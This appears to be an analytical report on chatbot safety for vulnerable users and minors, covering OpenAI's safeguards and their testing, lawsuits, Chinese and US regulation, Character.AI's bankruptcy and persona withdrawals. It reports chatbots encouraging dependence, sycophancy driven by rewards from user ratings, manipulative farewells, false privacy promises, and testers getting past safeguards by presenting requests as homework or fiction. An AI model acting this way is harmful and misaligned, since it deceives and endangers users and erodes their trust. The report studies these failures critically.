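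The baseline for the October improvement is also disputed. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, found that GPT-5 gave more dangerous answers than GPT-4o, especially about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. If CCDH was right, part of the October improvement only reversed a decline in August.

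Later models can also lose some of the gain. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model that OpenAI released in November 2025, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard cases for emotional reliance. Early measurements on live traffic also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse on the hard cases but clearly improved in live use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The hard cases are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so a model can get worse at recovering from those replies while getting better at the conversations most people have.

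All three sets of results concern what ChatGPT writes. None shows whether users became less reliant on it. Finding that out would require following the same people for months.

### Long conversations and safety summaries

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but offer a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also said its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

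Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, likewise found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in long ones. It had particular trouble when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas, which are both normal activities on a companion service.

By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of hard, long conversations. But DelusionEval later found that GPT-5.4 behaved worse with longer histories. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's later system cards include a benchmark in which simulated users put pressure on the model.

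Signs of risk may also be spread over many chats that each look harmless. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to deal with this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT uses the note in later conversations only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from ChatGPT's general memory. For example, if a user described a suicide plan on Monday, a vague question about medication on Thursday would no longer look routine.

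OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these gains in safe replies on difficult internal tests:

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% of replies to 60%, which leaves 40% failing, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% failing. The first column also includes the effect of retraining the model to use context within a chat, so it doesn't measure the effect of the summaries alone.

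In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, the accuracy average could mean that most summaries have a trivial flaw, or that five out of six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong. An error in a summary matters more than an error in one reply because it can affect later conversations, where the user may not know why ChatGPT has become cautious. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

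OpenAI's safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They do not cover dependence, although it shows mainly across conversations. The possible additions OpenAI mentions are biology and cybersecurity. Extending the summaries to dependence would raise harder privacy questions, because OpenAI would have to keep notes for months on people in no immediate danger. It would also have to decide what ChatGPT should do with such notes, for example one recording that a user has come back every night this week.

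### Break reminders, routing and crisis referrals

In July 2026, OpenAI began showing break reminders more often to teenagers who use ChatGPT for long periods. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes the aim as balanced habits but gives no figures on whether teenagers stop when prompted or how soon they return.

Routing is a stronger measure because it changes which model the user is talking to. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations that begin with another model to one it considers safer. Its results do not isolate the effect of routing. For instance, the 65% drop for suicide and self-harm reflects additional safeguards as well as the retrained model. OpenAI could measure the effect by leaving a random share of borderline conversations with the original model, though withholding routing from people in obvious danger would be unethical.

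When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested this with prompts that its clinical reviewers had judged to warrant a crisis resource. It ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on August 18, 2026. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share referring the user to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. However, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

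Crisis referrals became less frequent in the comparison, but teen mode may not have been the cause, because OpenAI also updated the underlying model that month (*GPT-5.6 August Updates*). Running the same prompts on adult accounts at both times would have helped to separate the two effects, since an equal fall there would suggest that the model update was the cause.

A referral can also appear next to harmful material. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a CCDH test in which ChatGPT responded that it could not design menus around extreme calorie limits, then gave hypothetical ones, including one for a day with no calories. CCDH counted such answers as harmful even if they included warnings. An operator that measures only how often its warnings appear would count the same answers as successes.

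### Age prediction and teen mode

Rules for teenagers apply only to accounts that the operator treats as belonging to teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens switches on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when it is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the stated age.

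ChatGPT's teen mode runs on the ordinary app and model, with added settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) bars its persona from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or suggesting that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness. These rules come close to banning the companion persona for minors.

Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults, then sent about 1,000 prompts over a week that suggested a much younger user, with mentions of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI's system never switched the accounts to teen mode. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts remained classified as adult.

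The model that writes the replies evidently does not control the account's classification, just as ChatGPT could not refer Allan Brooks's conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI has some reason not to act on one sentence, since an adult may be writing a story about a 13-year-old or asking on behalf of a child. It has less reason to ignore repeated statements backed by a week of consistent evidence. The test does not measure how often the system recognizes real teenagers, whose accounts have longer and more varied histories, but a week is a long time to go without the protections.

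On accounts that did have teen mode, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but its answers in conversations about friendship were no better after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A classifier that looks for romantic language would not flag that reply, but the reply encourages the dependence that OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the service an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

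### Alerts to parents

A parent who wants alerts must link their ChatGPT account to the teenager's, and the teenager has to agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and change some other settings, but cannot read the chats. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager breaks the link. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software and trained reviewers look for signs of serious self-harm risk and together determine whether to send an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for accounts it deactivates over violence, and in August it added alerts for eating disorders.

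Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked ChatGPT accounts, and no parent received an alert. A separate set of 450 prompts, 251 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource, produced two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The broader testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

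OpenAI rejected the findings and told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Linking accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks that the adult is the parent. Once accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media, which receives some funding from OpenAI, replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. That does not fully answer the objection, because the checks could take longer than three hours.

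A second test largely avoids this problem. In October 2026, CCDH, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, created four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland. The researchers linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day before starting. From each account, they asked the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, starting a new conversation for every question. Brinsa describes the procedure in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

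The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing during the five or more days that the researchers kept checking after the test. The Irish parent later got a second alert that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent was alerted to the conversations about eating disorders or drugs.

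The alerts failed on two of four accounts, a sample so small that the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 93%. The test does show that the same questions can produce an alert on one account and none on another. The results also complicate the Institute's explanation, because the British and Irish accounts were new and had no weeks-long history of sensitive conversations. Country, small differences in ChatGPT's answers or the judgment of individual reviewers might explain the inconsistency, but outsiders cannot see which conversations reached a reviewer.

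CCDH's summary is harsher than the result counted by account. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group said ChatGPT had failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is true if every risky conversation should trigger its own alert. But one timely warning about a crisis may be enough for a parent, so counting by crisis is probably fairest.

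CCDH judged 49 of the 120 initial answers harmful, or 41%. Its researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting the request as homework or fiction, and raised the total to 98, or 82%. The second figure measures resistance to a determined user, and neither figure is the chance that a typical teenager will receive a harmful answer. Tests made up of high-risk questions also cannot show how often parents get false alerts, which might lead a teenager to unlink the account or stop confiding in anyone.

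### Trusted Contact and human review

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate another adult for OpenAI to alert. The nominee has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without details or a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in.

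This order lets users speak for themselves before anyone else does. Reviewers can protect the contact from false alarms but not the user, who has already been told that a friend may hear about the conversation. After one mistaken warning, a user might remove the contact or avoid certain words. OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour, but the announcement includes no measured review times or figures on how many alerts turn out to be justified.

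Trusted Contact requires users to nominate someone in advance, and those who have withdrawn from everyone except the chatbot are the least likely to have anyone they could name. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted anyone during the weeks Brooks spent on his imaginary mathematics.

Human review is the most expensive safeguard to extend to more users. OpenAI says ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as the company estimates, that is about 1.5 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 125,000 hours a week, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. Limiting alerts to users with a linked parent or contact makes the work manageable, but everyone else has to rely on ChatGPT's replies.

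In August 2025, OpenAI said that reviewers could ban users who were planning to harm others and refer imminent threats to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Users can also try to reach a human by filing a report, but this has not worked well either. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company left nearly all of a set of reports about harmful content unanswered, so Brooks's experience with customer support was apparently not unusual.

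### Comparing operators

OpenAI objected to CCDH's latest test, arguing in part that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products. The objection has some merit, since a 41% failure rate would look worse if every competitor were at 20% than if every competitor were at 80%. A fair comparison would ask each service the same questions from accounts of the same age and record the answers, referrals and alerts.

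CCDH compared how ten leading chatbots respond to users planning violence. Slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) show that Meta AI and Perplexity assisted in nearly every test, while Anthropic's Claude did best and refused after detecting violent intent. That ranking may not apply to dependence, where users rarely ask for anything an operator would forbid. The closest comparisons for dependence are the simulated conversations in CoMPASS, which included Claude and xAI's Grok, and the audit of farewells on Replika and other companion apps. Both examined what the chatbots wrote, so their results cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures for live traffic or the tests of its alerts.

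### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat from under-18s' accounts. It first phased in daily time limits and set November 25 as the deadline for the full ban. For accounts that the company correctly identifies as minors', the ban is the most reliable safeguard because it prevents the conversations in which a character could encourage dependence, though it also ends conversations that were doing no harm.

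Like teen mode, the ban depends on age detection. The company's count of minors' accounts doesn't measure how well that detection works, because it excludes any minors who registered as adults and weren't detected.

Brinsa describes a test, brought to light by the bankruptcy case, in which a researcher posing as a 12-year-old chatted with a character that claimed to be 21. Character.AI's filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange, but the character then tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat. The test is evidence about the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors only if it took place after the ban began.

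To test this properly, researchers would need to repeat the ChatGPT test on Character.AI, using accounts registered to adults but used like a teenager's, and record how long each account keeps access to open-ended chat. They would also need to follow some of the teenagers who lost access, because if those teenagers move to a service with looser rules, the ban may improve Character.AI's record more than their safety.

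## Court files and laws: what operators knew and what they must now do

Outside testers could see whether a parent received an alert, but not why one account produced an alert and another did not. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that would explain this, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. A bereaved family often also has the user's full chat history. Researchers rarely obtain either the company's records or the chats. Litigation can also provide basic figures. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the count of more than 21.6 million US accounts to company records cited in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky.

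Court files are a selective record because the family's lawyers and the company's lawyers each quote the messages that most help their case. If the two sides settle, no jury weighs the competing selections.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, writes that he had a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a character on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

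Her lawyers did not yet have the company's internal records, so the complaint relied on the chats. It alleges that the character asked Sewell whether he had a plan to kill himself and later returned to the subject, but that no safeguard followed, and the service neither ended the conversations nor alerted his mother. The model could evidently recognize the subject, but its question was only generated text, like ChatGPT's promise to escalate Allan Brooks's case.

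Character Technologies said it had recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they type certain phrases. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protects its characters' output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product. The company and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no jury decided what the operator knew or should have done.

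### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. These flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

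The complaint alleges that despite these flags, OpenAI never ended a conversation, alerted his parents or passed the case to a person. If the figures are right, the rule for acting on flags mattered a great deal. A system that acted only on single messages flagged with over 90% confidence would have ignored 94% of the flags but still acted on the other 23. A system that counted flags per account would have shown at least a sixfold increase in four months.

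According to the complaint, detection also failed on the last night, when a photograph Adam sent of his preparations received a self-harm score of 0%. The surrounding conversation made the photograph's meaning plain, but a classifier that scored the image alone could not use that context.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used the chatbot. It also said that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

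The two accounts are compatible on the main facts, since ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times without anyone at OpenAI looking at the account. They differ over whether a referral is enough when the same user keeps coming back in the same state. As with Brooks, there are no figures for other users to compare these with. If tens of thousands of accounts collect 20 self-harm flags a week, OpenAI would have needed a large staff to review them all, but if only a few hundred do, its failure to look is much harder to defend. OpenAI's records could show how many there are, and a court could order the company to produce them.

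The Raines sued in San Francisco, where 33 suits against OpenAI are now coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a Lebanese father blames his 15-year-old son's death on dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT. A filter that looks for explicit statements of intent could easily miss such conversations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

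### When detection becomes evidence

In another suit against OpenAI, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defense that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn.

That defense is harder to make when a classifier has flagged the user hundreds of times. Operators therefore have a legal reason to avoid running detectors whose output they don't intend to act on. But a court may treat the failure to run a detector as negligence, particularly if a suitable one already exists. A law that requires detection removes the legal advantage of going without it.

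State governments have also begun to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes separate complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states have the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

### China's Interim Measures

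China's rules for companion services took effect on July 15, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them article by article. The rules cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of speaking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

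The Measures cover far more than the American state laws, as a comparison with California's SB 243 and New York's companion law shows:

| Duty | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Extreme distress, danger to life, overdependence, users who are minors | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal thoughts |
| Warn | That the user is talking to AI; after two hours of continuous use; on signs of overdependence | That the user is talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise; every three hours for known minors | That the user is talking to AI, at the start and at least every three hours |
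| Limit | No design that induces dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; time limits for minors | No content that encourages suicide; no sexually explicit material for known minors | No separate limits |
| Escalate | Encourage the user to seek help; contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
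| Report | Safety assessment filed with the provincial regulator | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No regular report |

In practice, the laws differ most on escalation. California and New York require the operator to refer the user to help, while China requires it to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details providers must collect at registration. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works similarly, but only for adults who choose to nominate someone.

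The legal summaries disagree about who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins list it among the steps a provider must take once a user shows signs of dependence. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as a duty toward every user, and Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, also reports it separately from the warnings about dependence. If the duty covers only dependent users, an operator must be able to detect dependence reliably; otherwise it needs only a timer. Trials have not yet shown whether such reminders reduce dependence.

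Some provisions of the Measures regulate the persona. Providers may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce dependence or damage users' real relationships, which would cover some forms of sycophancy. They may not use emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This rule prohibits the manipulative farewells that researchers found on five of six companion apps.

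A provider must file a safety assessment before it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one. It must do so again after a major technical change, or when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers eight areas:

- safety measures
- the handling of training data
- the response to users in crisis
- the number and ages of users and how long they spend on the service
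- the protection of minors and older people
- complaints
- the correction of earlier problems
- anything else that regulators consider important

Emotional dependence is not one of the eight, and Just Security notes that it is covered only indirectly, for instance through figures on how long people use the service. Those figures are a weak measure of dependence, since OpenAI's study with MIT found that emotional use varied widely even among the heaviest users. A provider could complete the assessment without estimating how many of its users are dependent. Regulators could get much of the missing information by asking how many people received an overdependence warning and whether they used the service less in the following months.

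The fines are small for a large company: normally at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The power to suspend a service gives regulators more leverage. App stores must also check that a provider has filed its assessment before they list its app.

Age checks are a weak point in China too. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, provided only that the app "may" require age verification. Real-name registration should make it easier to identify minors in China than in the United States, but minors can register with an adult's phone or identity number.

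### American laws and the federal inquiry

California and New York enforce their rules after something has gone wrong. In California, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. California's annual reports will make crisis referrals visible across operators, but a high count could mean that a service detects distress well, attracts more distressed people, or is large. The figures would be more useful alongside the number of users and a measure of how many cases the detector misses.

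Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on January 1, 2027. Just Security reports that both focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, but also prohibit certain manipulative tactics toward minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A companion chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it will be heartbroken if she leaves could therefore break the law, though that prohibition would not cover the same message to an adult.

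In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate companion chatbots, limit harm to young people, and inform users and parents of the risks. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. A published comparison of the seven companies' answers would still be valuable, because each operator now chooses its own measures and baselines.

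### Whether to regulate dependence itself

Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating dependence as a risk of its own, but without copying China's system. A product designed to create dependence can do harm even if it never mentions suicide and always identifies itself as a machine. For example, rules about minors, sexual content or suicide referrals would have done little for Allan Brooks, an adult whose delusion ChatGPT encouraged for weeks. A system that relies on lawsuits also tends to act only after someone is hurt.

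The first difficulty is deciding what to regulate. Just Security concedes that a chatbot that harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent, and that regulators will struggle to separate companionship from entertainment, support or addiction. Lawmakers must also decide which products to cover. A writing assistant can become a confidant without any change to its design, and the Measures leave providers to judge when that amounts to "sustained emotional interaction".

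Privacy is a more serious objection, because an operator that looks for dependence has to keep and analyze months of intimate conversations from all its users, most of whom are in no danger. China's Measures require encryption, generally forbid sharing chats with third parties without consent, and let users copy and delete their histories. They also require separate consent before a provider trains models on sensitive personal information. These rules limit outsiders' access to the chats and the provider's use of them, but the duty to detect dependence still gives the provider a reason to examine them. Where users register under their real names, the provider ends up with a record of named people's emotional weaknesses.

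The third problem is that an unclear rule can lead companies to remove more than it requires. Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all withdrew user-created characters around the deadline, while smaller apps kept running. If a company cannot tell which characters a regulator will consider too affectionate, it is safer to remove them all, even if this hurts the people attached to them. Some of those people will probably move to the smaller apps, which may have weaker safeguards.

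These objections apply much less to rules about specific chatbot behavior. An inspector can have a simulated user say goodbye 200 times, as researchers have already done, and check whether the companion's replies try to keep the user from leaving. The test doesn't require reading anyone's chats or deciding who is dependent. Banning such replies to adults as well as minors would be a sensible first step for American states. The ban would not catch companions that encourage dependence in subtler ways, and regulators would still need evidence from real conversations to identify those.

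### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Safety duties and privacy promises depend on the operator continuing to exist. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. By then, at least seven families had sued over suicides or other harm (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company hoped to sell the platform as a working service, and said it would otherwise wind it down (Character.AI Team, 2026, *An Update on Character.ai*).

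The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had changed it on July 1, while already looking for a buyer. The policy allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold, but when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them it would share nothing without their permission. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a similar promise that a "therapist" character made to testers from two consumer groups. The model could not guarantee such a promise because it had no control over what the company did with the chats, but a user had little reason to know that.

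The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of Character.ai. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract omitted all nine. In November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created one day earlier, and tried to keep the name of the firm's backer secret.

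A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the records linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Monitoring therefore creates a real privacy risk, because scores that an operator may have created to protect vulnerable people would identify those people to a buyer. The states also complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court or users. The judge still let the bid open the auction, on condition that the company name the firm's backer, the investment company Octave Advisors.

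It was unclear which privacy promises the buyer would have to keep. A policy analyst told Smalley that the existing privacy policy would bind the buyer unless users agreed to changes. The attorneys general argued that under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have to follow the policy or honor requests to delete data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also found no requirement in the contract to keep existing protections. The court ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

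The terms improved before the auction ended, and Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The deal excludes under-18s' accounts and data. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

The exclusion of minors probably leaves gaps. It misses any 15-year-old who registered as an adult without the company noticing. The states had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18 no longer has an under-18 account. The sale also includes the company's AI models, which keep whatever they learned from a child's chats after the child's account is removed. Jones argues that the company may have built these models from data it had no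 right to use, and wanted the court to pause the sale until this was settled.

A new owner would have to obey companion-chatbot laws as the operator of the service, but it is less clear who would be responsible for past harm. The opening offer included only some liabilities, so families with outstanding claims may have to seek payment from what remains of the bankrupt company. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. At its hearing on December 7 and 8, 2026, the court can still make that commitment a condition of the sale.

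## Personas changed or withdrawn for everyone at once

When an operator changes or withdraws a persona, it often does so for every user on the same day, including people who have talked to that persona for years. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but can study somewhat as if they had. When everyone loses a companion on the same date, a sharp change in users' mood that week probably has something to do with the loss. A comparison between people who give up a companion and people who keep one is harder to interpret, because the first group may have been unhappier all along.

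When a change affects every user's companion at once, the natural experiment has no control group, so researchers need a substitute comparison, such as the same weeks of the previous year. They also rarely have measurements from before the change, because operators seldom announce it early enough for anyone to run a survey. Most studies therefore rely on public posts, but people who post are not typical users, and a crisis prompts posts from people who had never posted before.

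### Replika without erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's operator, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version.

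De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. Software classified the mood of each post and searched for terms such as "I feel alone" or "refund".

| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
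| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers had no control group, so they compared the removal with the same period in 2022 and with a different Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point in the 2022 period and by 4 points around the other update. Neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is therefore likely to explain the rise.

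The fivefold increase in the share of posts with mental health terms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it starts from four posts. At the earlier rate, about 13 of the 9,721 later posts would have included such terms, so there were about 50 more than expected in less than four weeks. Some of those people may have been just as depressed in January and not written about it. But many users did blame the update. The researchers read 100 posts the software had labelled sad, and 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika. In 40, the writer felt the companion was gone altogether, although it and the account still existed.

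De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts cannot establish causation. The data also end in February, so they cannot show how long the distress lasted or whether the March restoration relieved it.

The team then ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions, who imagined an update and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn. The rating was 51 if the companion turned cold and 8 if nothing changed. The option to return to the old version lowered the first rating to 39, a worthwhile improvement but a reduction of only about a quarter. The same option raised the rating from 8 to 16 when the companion had not changed, perhaps because it made users suspect that it had.

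Users can also experience an upgrade as a loss. In a further experiment with 302 users, imagining a companion that only understood language better raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. Imagining a more capable one that was also in love with over 600 other users raised it to 40. People often predict their feelings badly, but these results suggest that operators should not expect users to welcome a better model as an improvement in their companion.

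### The last days of Soulmate

Soulmate, another companion app, closed in 2023. Its users learned of the closure a few days ahead, and Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, saw them discussing it online. According to Scientific American, she got ethics approval within about 24 hours, so she could question people before and after the shutdown.

The 58 users who answered mostly described the loss as a death, some literally and others as a metaphor. Many coped with it together with their companion. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI companion company dies") reports that some users explained to their companion what was about to happen, while others distanced themselves early. Some planned a last scene in which user and companion sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers stopped.

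Most users tried to copy the persona so they could recreate it on another service. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), people who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for something they could not get back.

A few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works. The study cannot show how common each reaction was, since people who were not bothered by the closure had less reason to respond. It shows what people did with a few days' notice, but not how much the notice helped them, because it has no comparison with users who received no warning.

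### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI changed the persona of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI missed the problem even though it had a comparison group, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, a bias that also appeared in Anthropic's data on flagged chats.

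OpenAI checked the new version in three main ways before the release:

- **Offline tests**, which put fixed sets of questions to a model, generally looked good. None of those required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance but had not made it part of the release process.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. They seemed to like it.
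- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

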